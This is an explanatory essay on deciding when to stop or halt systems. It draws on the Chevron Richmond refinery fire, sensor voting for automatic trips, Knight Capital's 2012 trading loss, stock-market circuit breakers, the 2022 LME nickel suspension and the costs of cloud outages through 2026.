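In a 2010 study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, the RAD Group found that the workers intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They held back mainly because they expected the other person to become angry or defensive, or because they did not think they could stop the work. The figure mostly reflects how people deal with a colleague's behaviour, so it may not predict how often they would challenge a decision to keep a plant running.

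Chevron had some warning from its own surveys. In 2008, 68% of the refinery's operators and mechanics said they would stop unsafe work by anyone at any time, while 95% said this was how things should be. Among managers and engineers, the share who said they would stop such work fell from 77% in 2008 to 64% in 2010. CSB called the drop statistically significant, but only 47 managers and engineers had answered in 2008. A standard comparison of the two percentages gives about a one-in-nine chance of a gap this large even if attitudes had not changed.

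The evidence that workers had become more afraid is stronger. The share of operators and mechanics who said that stopping unsafe work "could get you in trouble" rose from 7% to 12%, and each survey had more than 360 answers from this group. By the same comparison, a difference this large would have about a one-in-sixty chance of occurring if nothing had changed. In 2010 only 39% said that people would stop unsafe work knowing that the company would back them.

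### Getting used to leaks

Normalisation of deviance, an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* launch, is the process by which people come to accept events that are not supposed to happen. It helps explain why the drift Rasmussen described can go unnoticed.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found signs of reluctance to shut down at Richmond. In April 2010, a pipe carrying hot jet fuel began to leak in another unit. Operators raised serious safety concerns, but the unit ran for two more days and shut down only after the leak had become much worse. In 2012, the group responding to the leak did not shut the unit down when they saw escaping vapour, or even after the first small fire. Two incidents are not enough to show how common this was, since leaks that led to a prompt shutdown would have attracted much less attention.

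Leaks that ended well can make the next one look safe, as with the shuttle's damaged seals. A pinhole leak may be safe, but a pipe that has corroded evenly over a wide area can burst. Chevron's corrosion manual contained this warning, but the group at the scene had no specialist who could tell them that this leak might be the more dangerous kind.

### Repairs refused at planned shutdowns

Chevron could have replaced the pipe during a planned shutdown (a "turnaround"). Sulphur compounds in crude oil react with the iron in hot steel and gradually thin it. Carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as carbon steel with more silicon. The 52-inch section that burst contained 0.01% silicon, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16% and had lost much less metal. Inspectors had mostly measured the pipe at elbows and other fittings, where the silicon content is usually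 higher, and had no regular measuring point on the section that failed.

In 2002 an inspector measured that section on his own initiative and found that it had lost about a third of its thickness. Under company guidelines he recorded this as a note, separate from the regular measurements, and nobody measured the section again. He asked for a more resistant pipe at the 2007 turnaround. The planning team, which used fixed criteria to limit turnarounds to necessary work, refused the request because the regular measurements showed enough metal.

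In 2009 Chevron's corrosion specialists recommended that refineries inspect every section of pipes like this one. Engineers at Richmond asked instead to replace the pipe at the 2011 turnaround with steel containing 9% chromium, which corrodes about a ninth as fast. By then, the planners had dropped a criterion that allowed work needed to secure ten years of operation. They rejected the request because no hard data showed that the pipe would fail within five years.

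As at Davis-Besse, the evidence needed to justify a shutdown was hard to get without shutting down. When staff asked to inspect every section of certain pipes during another unit's turnaround in 2011, the planners told them to do it while the unit was running. Some employees thought this was unsafe, and the refinery's database classed any pipe above 450°F as too hot to inspect during operation. During the crude unit's turnaround, crews found that a 12-inch pipe connected to the 8-inch pipe was so thin that they had to replace parts of it immediately. The 8-inch pipe was the same age, was made to the same specification and carried the same oil, but nobody then inspected all of it.

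Staff also relaxed the refinery's pre-set trigger for reviewing thin pipes. Measurements in 2011 suggested that the 8-inch pipe would fall below its alert thickness of 0.14 inches before 2016. An engineer had calculated a much lower safe minimum for one short stretch. An inspector mistakenly applied that minimum to the whole pipe and so lowered the alert thickness to 0.10 inches, which allowed the pipe to stay in service until 2016. A trigger gives little protection if one person can change it when the system is about to reach it.

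Chevron's findings after the fire help explain the planners' reluctance. The company inspected about 4,600 pipe sections in the crude unit and found only four corroding faster than their neighbours. Before the accident, inspectors would have found nothing unusual in more than 99.9% of the sections, although any of the four might eventually have burst. The planners may have been right that most inspections would find nothing, but they were wrong to treat missing measurements as evidence that the pipe was sound.

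Staff could have appealed to the crude unit's manager, but nobody did, and investigators could not say whether an appeal would have worked. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017) reports that Chevron's four US refineries had by then a database of refused and deferred work, showing who made each decision. In its guidance, Chevron tells the person who requested the work that they can seek another review.

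### Shutdown criteria fixed in advance

When the pipe began to leak, the refinery had no written procedure for deciding how to respond. In a statement on its final report, CSB (2015) also criticised the industry's guidance as inconsistent and permissive. In one document, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, advised only that a site "may want to create" a procedure for investigating leaks.

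Chevron has since introduced a leak protocol. Staff must clear nonessential people from the area, and a group that includes operators, inspectors and engineers must meet at a safe distance to work through a checklist. It covers the likely cause of the leak, the pipe's corrosion history, its pressure and temperature, and whether the fluid is toxic or hot enough to ignite by itself. The protocol also lists when they must shut the unit down. The CSB concluded that a leak like the one in 2012 would now require a shutdown.

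The agency recommended a similar rule for the whole industry. Staff should isolate a leak that poses an immediate danger, for example because the fluid is toxic or close to the temperature at which it ignites by itself. If they cannot isolate it, they should shut the unit down. At Richmond, operators could have established shortly after finding the puddle that the leak was dangerous and that they could not isolate it. They spent the afternoon trying to work out why the pipe was leaking and how likely it was to burst, but they would not have needed to know either to apply the rule.

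Fixed criteria also make it easier for a junior employee to speak up, because the employee can point out that a leak meets a written condition without challenging a manager's judgement. The agency also objected that the industry's guidance did not recommend isolation or a shutdown when responders could not prove that a leaking line was safe to keep in service.

A written trigger for shutting down causes some additional false stops, since a hot pipe may drip for a harmless reason. People can also argue about whether a danger is "immediate", and they can apply a clear rule wrongly if they have the wrong temperature. Someone still has to recognise that the system has met the trigger and order the stop.

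### Automatic trips and sensor voting

An automatic trip removes that step. Typically, sensors measure something such as pressure, and a controller closes valves if the readings exceed a limit. This works only for dangers that the sensors can detect. At 40 drops a minute, the drip at Richmond was a few millionths of the flow through the pipe, so a flow meter would probably not have detected it.

Automatic trips can also make both kinds of error. A sensor may cause a missed stop by failing to respond to a real danger, or a false stop by giving a false reading. Engineers can reduce these errors by installing several sensors and choosing how many must signal danger before the plant stops. One-of-two voting requires a signal from either of two sensors, while two-of-three voting requires signals from any two of three.

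Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives formulas for comparing these arrangements. Let d be the rate at which one sensor develops a hidden fault that would stop it responding, and T the time between tests. If faults are rare and independent, the chance that the sensors fail when needed is approximately:

- one sensor: dT / 2
- one of two: (dT)² / 3
- two of three: (dT)²

The first formula holds because a hidden fault lasts, on average, half the time between tests. One-of-two voting fails only when both sensors are faulty at the same time. The chance of this rises with the square of the time since the last test, and its average over the interval is (dT)² / 3. Two-of-three voting fails if any two sensors have failed, and three sensors form three pairs, so the result is three times as large.

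Let f be the rate at which one sensor gives a false signal and R the time needed to repair it. The expected rate of false stops is f for one sensor and 2f for one-of-two voting, since either sensor can cause a stop. For two-of-three voting it is about 6f²R, because any of the three sensors may give the first false signal, and one of the other two must then give one before the first is repaired.

Suppose that each sensor has a dangerous failure rate of 0.02 a year and a yearly test, gives 0.1 false signals a year and takes 72 hours to repair. The results for independent failures are:

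| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed | False stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One of two | 0.00013 | 0.2 |
| Two of three | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

One-of-two voting is the least likely to miss a danger, but it doubles the number of false stops. Two-of-three voting is about three times as likely to miss a danger, but causes a false stop only about once in 2,000 years. These figures cover only the sensors, and a stuck valve or faulty controller could still prevent the trip from working.

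### When the sensors fail together

The formulas assume that sensors fail independently, but the same dirt, design fault or maintenance mistake can disable several at once. Engineers usually allow for this by assigning a share of failures, β, to common causes, which adds β × dT / 2 to the chance of failure on demand. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives formulas from the international standard in which the common-cause term is the same for one-of-two and two-of-three voting, so adding a third sensor does not reduce it.

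*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested a β of 15% for instruments that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, compared with 6% in an earlier industry handbook. Results varied widely between installations, so the average may be a poor guide to any one plant.

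With a β of 15%, the chance of failing when needed rises to about 0.0016 for one-of-two voting and 0.0018 for two-of-three. Two sensors are only about six times as reliable as one, instead of 75 times. If the same share applies to false signals, two-of-three voting causes about 0.015 false stops a year, or one every 65 years. That is 30 times the rate for independent failures but still far below the 0.2 a year for one-of-two voting.

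Human checks can fail together in the same way. The 40 people at the Richmond leak relied on the same misleading measurements, so their judgments of the pipe's condition were not independent.

The choice of arrangement also depends on who pays for an accident. Suppose that a real danger arises once every ten years, a missed stop costs $1 billion and a false stop costs $2 million. With a β of 15%, and leaving out the price of the sensors, the expected yearly costs are:

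| Arrangement | Operator bears the whole accident loss | Operator bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | $1.2 million | $0.30 million |
| One of two | $0.56 million | $0.42 million |
| Two of three | $0.21 million | $0.05 million |

An operator that bears a tenth of accident losses would do better without a second sensor that can stop the plant by itself, if adding one is the only option. The extra false stops would cost the operator more than it saved from avoided accidents, even though the sensor would more than halve the total cost when all accident losses are counted. Two-of-three voting is the cheapest arrangement whether the calculation includes all accident losses or only the operator's share, so with that option the operator no longer has to accept more false stops for greater safety.

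False stops can also make a plant more dangerous, because restarts are risky and because, as Ye points out, operators who lose trust in a trip may bypass it. In the example above, bypassing a two-of-three trip for 1% of the year, or about three and a half days, would add about 0.01 to the chance of a missed stop, more than five times the risk from the sensors themselves.

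## Trading halts: Knight Capital, market circuit breakers and the nickel market

Financial markets use automatic trips too, because trading software can lose money faster than people can work out what is wrong. The American stockbroker Knight Capital had no trip on the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, a fault made the program buy and sell shares that nobody had asked for. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million.

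### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took in customers' orders, split them up where necessary and sent them to exchanges. SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

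In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work. On that server the switch still started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement with the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what followed. From about 8:01 am, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to disconnect SMARS at very little cost. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

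When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In response to 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account for trades the system could not match to customer orders. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because several systems fed the same account. Their monitoring screen did not display position limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

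The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. A rollback is normally a less disruptive alternative to a pause, but the older version contained the fault, so Power Peg started on those servers as well.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. This affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some better.

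### A stop that would have been cheap

Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that anyone kept SMARS running to save money. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, and most of it fell on Knight itself. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting the program after five minutes would have avoided about $410 million. If disconnecting it for the day would have cost the firm $10 million, the pause threshold was about 2.4%, and Knight should have disconnected if it saw a greater chance than that of a serious fault.

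The failure at Knight Capital happened because staff did not recognise the warnings they had, and nobody had told the technology team when to disconnect a faulty system. Making the firm liable for the damage would not have helped much, since it was already paying for most of it.

An automatic limit could have stopped the program. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were collecting, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, and even a $200 million limit would have stopped the program within a minute and a half. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

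Knight was also breaking a rule that had applied for about a year. The market access rule, or Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. It requires them to have:

- controls that block orders once a customer or the whole firm exceeds a pre-set credit or capital limit
- controls that block orders with mistaken prices or sizes, and duplicate orders
- controls to ensure that trading complies with other regulations
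- a written description of these controls, a review at least once a year, and a yearly certificate from the chief executive that they comply with the rule

The rule lets each firm choose its own limits, as long as they are reasonable. The SEC interpreted the rule's general requirement for risk controls to cover emergencies, and found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

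Knight had checked its compliance mainly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders. Knight later paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost in the market, to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

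### How the market-wide circuit breaker works

In finance, a circuit breaker is a pre-set trigger that halts or restricts trading when prices move too far. American exchanges introduced one for the whole stock market after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady pointed out that trading had partly stopped that day anyway, as systems failed and buyers disappeared. It argued that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

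The current breaker uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Before trading starts, a computer calculates the index levels that are 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous close. From 9:30 am it checks the index every second. If the index falls to one of these levels, the computer sends a warning message and the exchanges halt trading in every stock. After a 15-minute halt, they reopen each stock with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.

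| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm to the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. Neither applies after 3:25 pm, so that the market can close in an orderly way at 4 pm.

The exchanges revised the trigger several times before arriving at these levels. They first set it at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones, which was about 12% in 1988. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but on 27 October 1997 it halted the market after a fall of 4.54%. Falls of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. The industry and SEC staff considered this a false stop, and the exchanges switched to percentages, starting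 at 10%. In May 2010 the market fell about 9%, which was too little to trigger a halt, and recovered within minutes. Two years later the exchanges lowered the first step to 7%. At Richmond an inspector had relaxed the trigger by mistake, but a trigger can also become too sensitive or too lax without anyone changing it.

The new levels first came into use in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. An industry study, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), gives the details of four halts:

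| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds in each of the four halts, and every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The connected options and futures markets were a little slower to halt. About 5,000 options trades went through after the four halts had begun, and the options exchanges cancelled them. Staff at the Chicago futures exchange CME listened to a conference call and halted trading by hand, about a minute after the stock market halted.

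It is harder to say whether the halts calmed anyone. The working group, made up of exchanges with advice from trading firms, concluded that they had, because prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the breaker permanent. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving little or no earlier trading to compare, and share prices are usually most volatile at the opening and settle down without a halt. The SEC did find that the halts had caused no apparent harm. The exchanges must now report on any future halt within six months, and review the rules after any fall of more than 5%.

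### The magnet effect

Some economists think a circuit breaker can help cause the fall that triggers it. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell early, because they will be unable to sell until it ends. This is especially worrying for those who have borrowed to buy shares and may need cash quickly. Others who expect this early selling have a reason to sell earlier still. If enough people do so, prices fall faster as they approach the trigger. Automatic trips in a refinery do not have this problem, because an approaching trip does not raise the pressure in a pipe.

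In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and his co-authors modelled the same market with and without a circuit breaker and found that having one generally lowered prices, according to MIT Sloan, Chen's business school. Chen also questioned whether it had been necessary to halt trading so often in March 2020, when the economy was going through a real shock.

China's experience is the best-known evidence for the magnet effect. On 1 January 2016, China introduced a breaker that halted the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended the breaker that night.

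The design gave traders a strong reason to sell quickly after the first halt, because a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. The United States had made nearly the same mistake in October 1997. Prices kept falling when trading resumed after the first halt, and when the day's loss reached about 7%, a second halt closed the market early. People who studied that day suspected that the two triggers were too close together and that the threat of an early close had added to the selling. Under current US rules, the market has to fall another six percentage points after the first halt to trigger a second, which also lasts only 15 minutes.

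In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited the Chinese evidence and recommended raising the first American trigger from 7% to 10%. But investors were also worried about the economy and the currency that week, so prices in China might have fallen quickly even without traders racing to sell before a halt.

The American halts of March 2020 are some evidence against the magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group noted that on 11 March the index fell just over 6% and then recovered before reaching 7%. After each of the four halts it fell further, but it never reached 13%. This is weak evidence, because how far prices fell after a halt is a poor guide to how traders behaved just before it. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, which left traders almost no time to rush to sell.

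Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body, tested the idea more directly with detailed records of trades and quotes from the same month. They found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own breakers, and four halts in ten days are a small sample. Still, the predicted effect looks more likely where the steps are close together and the next one ends trading for the day. Nobody knows how American traders would behave near the 20% step, because the market has not come close to it since the current rules began.

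### The nickel market in March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had no circuit breaker that stopped trading and relied on its managers to suspend a market if they judged it "disorderly". On 8 March 2022 they suspended nickel trading after the price had more than tripled in little over a day. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, explained in *Final Notice* (2025) why they acted so late.

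The LME had automatic price bands, which rejected orders too far from recent prices. One band limited the jump from one trade to the next, and a much wider one limited how far the price could move over a longer period. Over several years, the staff who watched the market had developed a habit of switching off the bands when prices moved quickly, so that genuine orders could get through. No written policy allowed this, and they had never consulted senior managers. In October 2021 they warned in an internal report that switching off the bands left the market unprotected against typing errors and faulty trading programs, but the practice continued.

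Nickel was already rising after Russia, a large producer, invaded Ukraine. On Monday 7 March the price opened at just under $30,000 a tonne and hit the wider band, which had never happened with any metal. Staff in Hong Kong then widened the band from $2,350 to $6,000. The Shanghai exchange's circuit breaker halted nickel trading there after a 12% rise. The Hong Kong staff asked colleagues in London whether the LME should consider a circuit breaker too, and the colleagues replied that the LME did not use them.

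By the afternoon the price had passed $47,000. Traders who had bet on a fall faced huge margin calls (demands for cash to cover possible losses), and several of the LME's member firms had paid late. Some members asked for a price cap, but a committee that met at 4 pm decided against one for the time being. The committee worried that a cap would block a genuine change in the price and have unintended consequences, and most of those on it expected the price to fall when trading resumed. One board member had warned earlier that a suspension might only postpone an even bigger move.

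These were reasonable concerns. Mining companies and manufacturers use the LME to protect themselves against price changes, which they cannot do while it is closed. The managers also could not see the large private bets on nickel, made outside the exchange, that were driving much of the rise. But the LME's policy put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop trading, since it generally left trading alone unless the market had become disorderly. The committee also had no tested rules for a price limit that it could apply at short notice.

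The larger mistake was to put off the decision without arranging for anyone to make it overnight. That evening the LME told the FCA that it would review the price between 8 and 9 am, although trading was due to restart at 1 am. If nickel was still rising at the review, managers would consider "how much further we will let it rise".

### A night shift without the power to stop

Usually only two people, in Hong Kong, watched the market overnight, and they had no authority to suspend trading. They had phone numbers for managers in London, but nobody had told them about the committee's concerns or asked them to call if nickel kept rising. In the handover note, London staff explained how often they had switched off the price bands that day and warned that it might happen again.

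As the price rose, the Hong Kong staff sent emails to addresses that nobody monitored at night, while traders called to complain that the system was rejecting their orders. At 4:49 am, with nickel at about $60,000, the staff switched off the price bands. They saw this as a normal way to let the market find its price, and they had never been trained to treat an extreme move as a sign of disorder. By 6:08 am the price had reached $101,365. The wider band had limited increases to $6,000 an hour. If it had stayed on at that setting, the price could have risen by about $8,000 in those 79 minutes instead of more than $41,000.

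A board member happened to wake at about 5:30 am and saw the nickel price on his phone. Managers began discussing a suspension at 6:07 am and stopped trading at 8:15 am, 45 minutes before the next margin calls were due. Those calls would have totaled $19.7 billion and probably caused several members to default. None of the managers knew that morning that the price bands were off.

The LME then cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $13.4 billion. It reopened the market on 16 March with a 5% limit on daily price changes, which it raised in steps to 15% over the following days. It did not restore nickel trading in Asian hours for another year.

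The cancellations moved much of the cost of the late halt onto traders who had sold nickel at high prices. Two of them, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, sued for about $470 million in total. The High Court dismissed the claims in 2023. It found the cancellations lawful and within the exchange's discretion, according to the law firm Macfarlanes in *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in October 2024.

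The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million in March 2025, its first fine against a British exchange. It penalised the LME for weak arrangements for getting a warning to someone who could act, especially at night, for disabling the price bands, and for failing to write down and publish its policies on them. It did not penalise the exchange for waiting on 7 March, or for suspending the market and cancelling the trades. The LME had also taken more than two months to tell the FCA that the bands had been off, though the FCA did not allege that the delay was deliberate.

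### Automatic, rule-based and discretionary halts

An exchange can let a computer carry out a halt, require staff to carry it out under a fixed rule, or leave the decision to managers. The cases from 2020 and 2022 allow a rough comparison:

| | Automatic: US stocks | Fixed rule, carried out by staff: Chicago futures | Discretionary: London nickel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Computer checks the index every second | About one minute after the trigger | About two hours after managers began discussing it |
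| Predictability | Traders know the trigger in advance | Traders know the trigger in advance | Traders could not know whether or when a halt would come |
| Trades cancelled | About 5,000 options trades over four halts | None | About $13.4 billion of nickel trades |

Discretion also led to the most legal trouble. The LME won in court, but only after a long dispute about whether its managers had used their powers properly. When an exchange follows a published rule that its regulator has approved, a trader who loses money has less to dispute. A firm can still face penalties under such rules if it fails to build the required controls, as Knight did.

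Managers can consider factors that a rule does not foresee, such as whether a price is rising because of a real shortage or because some traders are in trouble. Their judgment helps only if someone with authority is awake and has the right information. A short automatic halt can give managers time to decide whether a longer stop is necessary. If the LME had used one at night, its managers would also have been much less likely to sleep through the rise.

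The LME has since made members report their large private positions every week, and in 2025 the FCA issued new rules, in policy statement PS 25/1, to address the risks these positions pose to exchanges. Longer trading hours raise the staffing problem in other markets. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X, a stock exchange that planned to trade for 23 hours each weekday. Under the rules made permanent in 2022, the market-wide breaker starts monitoring the index only at 9:30 am. Futures in Chicago have had a 7% limit on overnight moves since October 2020, but that limit does not stop people trading the shares themselves. The trading firm Optiver, in *Market-wide circuit breakers*, praised how well exchanges had coordinated in March 2020 during regular hours, when their staff were at work and expecting a halt.

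## Cloud outages and the price of downtime

Cloud companies rent out computers and software over the internet, and thousands of businesses may depend on the same provider. When a provider has an outage, insurers, analysts and the provider try to estimate what the downtime cost. Most of these outages are accidents, so they help in measuring the cost of stopping a system but are little help in judging how willing people are to stop one.

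### What a provider pays and what its customers lose

The simplest way to price downtime is to count the provider's lost revenue. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, gives an example in which a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would add 0.09% to revenue, or $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. By the same method, pausing a service that earns $1 million a year would cost about $114 an hour.

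This leaves out what customers lose. A service level agreement covers part of their loss. It is a contract that promises a level of service and sets a consequence, usually a refund, if the provider misses it. Google's *Service Level Objectives* distinguishes this from a service level objective, which is only a target. Google Search has no such agreement with the public, but an outage still costs Google advertising revenue and damages its reputation.

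Amazon's Compute Service Level Agreement, in its 2022 version, promises 99.99% availability to customers who spread their rented servers across at least two separate groups of data centres in a region. If Amazon misses the target, it owes a credit:

| Availability over the month | Credit, as a share of the month's bill for the affected servers |
|---|---|
| 99% to just under 99.99% | 10% |
| 95% to just under 99% | 30% |
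| Below 95% | 100% |

Customers have to claim the credit, which Amazon normally takes off later bills, and they generally have no right to other compensation for the downtime.

Suppose an online shop pays Amazon $20,000 a month for servers and loses $10,000 of profit for every hour it cannot sell. If all its servers are unreachable for 12 hours in a 31-day month, availability is 1 − 12/744, or 98.4%. The shop loses $120,000 and gets a credit of $6,000, which covers 5% of the loss. To get a full refund of $20,000, the outage would have to last more than 37.2 hours, by which time the shop would have lost $372,000.

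A service credit is based on the customer's bill, not on the harm the outage did, so a provider that considered only credits would pause too readily. The fear of losing customers is probably a stronger reason to keep running. After a long Microsoft outage in November 2026, Ehsan (2026) warned in *We Let the World Down* that the larger loss might be one that no service credit could cover, with many customers soon due to renew their contracts.

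### What the CrowdStrike and Amazon failures cost

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The update supplied 21 input fields to software that expected 20. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) gives the most widely quoted estimate of the damage, a direct loss of $5.4 billion to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

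Parametrix, which monitors thousands of technology companies' status reports, combined this kind of data with a model of financial losses and found that the failure had disrupted 124 of the 499 companies. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that the $5.4 billion total covers lost revenue and extra expenses, with healthcare losing the most at $1.94 billion. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. That average must cover only the 124 disrupted companies, since dividing the total among all 499 would give about $11 million each.

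Parametrix's estimate is probably too low for the whole economy, because it left out smaller firms, companies outside the United States and losses among the disrupted companies' customers. But Parametrix sells insurance against outages, and it published its figure within a week, before most companies had counted their losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total. Gorelick (2024) reported that two other firms that analyse insurance risk, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, agreed that most of the damage was uninsured.

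On 20 October 2025, two automated systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, tried to update the same data at once. The resulting outage reportedly lasted up to 12 hours. Using a model of insurers' exposure to cloud failures, CyberCube estimated that the outage had affected nearly 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million. It thought the lower end more likely, partly because it expected AWS to reimburse customers and some companies not to bother claiming.

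These figures are for insured losses, which can be far smaller than the full cost. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that policies covering a supplier's failure often have low limits and pay nothing for the first eight hours or more. If insurance covered 10% to 20% of the AWS losses, as Parametrix assumed for CrowdStrike, the full cost would be between $190 million and $5.8 billion. That range is doubtful, since insurance may cover a smaller share of the losses from a short outage.

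### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email, Teams and other office services failed in many countries. Microsoft attributed the failure to a network capacity upgrade and a hidden software bug. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reported that severe disruption lasted about 18 hours and the whole event about 38. Although the outage lasted much longer than most policies' waiting periods, CyberCube thought insured losses would most likely be under $100 million, because customers had mainly been inconvenienced and had found other ways to work. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected $300 million to $500 million, and the insurance broker Acrisure expected $700 million.

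Anderson Economic Group, a US consultancy, put the total damage at more than $7 billion, according to Life.ru's *Ущерб от глобального сбоя Microsoft оценили более чем в $7 млрд* (2026), a Russian report citing the German newspaper Bild. According to the same report, customers might demand refunds of about $830 million for one day's subscriptions. That figure is almost certainly too high, because it implies subscription income of around $300 billion a year, more than Microsoft's entire revenue in the year to June 2025. *How Much Did Outlook Crash Cost Microsoft?* (2026), from the local radio station 97 Rock, gives Microsoft's own estimate of its costs as $200 million to $300 million. If that estimate and the $7 billion are roughly right, Microsoft bore about 3% to 4% of the total, close to the 5% in the online shop example.

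| Outage | Estimated total loss | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion, large US companies only | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| AWS, October 2025 | No comparable estimate | $38 million to $581 million |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | More than $7 billion | Under $100 million to $700 million |

Totals like these can exaggerate the damage by treating delayed work as lost work. An employee who cannot send an email on Thursday may send it on Friday. In SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026), the economist Kevin Sylwester said the overall effect would be small if activity rebounded the next day, and doubted that anyone would see the outage in economic data six months later. Airlines cannot recover cancelled flights so easily, which may be why they had the highest average loss in the CrowdStrike failure.

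Anderson Economic Group also estimated that technology failures in November 2026, including Microsoft's and others that disrupted flights and banking, cost the United States more than $6 billion. That made November the second-costliest month for such disruptions this century, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026).

Money is a poor measure of some of the harm that outages cause. In October 2026 a damaged underground cable cut the power to a Google data centre in London, and a fault in the controls delayed the return of power. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that some services failed for about six hours and that the affected customers included hospitals, courts and banks. It also lists several outages of Anthropic's AI model Claude in August.

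### Estimates from companies that sell monitoring tools

Splunk, a division of the technology company Cisco, estimates that downtime and degraded service cost the world's 2,000 largest companies $600 billion a year, 50% more than two years earlier. Splunk has an interest in a high estimate because it sells software for detecting such problems. Fang presents the figure in *The AI Paradox and the Hidden Costs of Downtime*, published on Splunk's own site, and recommends collecting and analysing more of the data that Splunk's products handle.

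*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) reports Splunk's estimates that downtime costs an average of $300 million per company a year and that a minute of it can cost $15,000, or $900,000 an hour. At that rate, a company would need about 333 hours of downtime a year, or two weeks, to lose $300 million. This is possible if Splunk counts many separate systems and includes periods when they were only slow, but the total would then not measure the cost of companies stopping completely. New Relic, which like Splunk sells monitoring software, puts the cost of a serious outage at $1.85 million an hour, about twice Splunk's hourly figure.

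Splunk also reports that every technology leader it surveyed had experienced an AI-related outage in the past year, which suggests that it defined "AI-related" broadly. The surveys show which costs managers worry about, but their totals are too uncertain to use as the cost of a pause.

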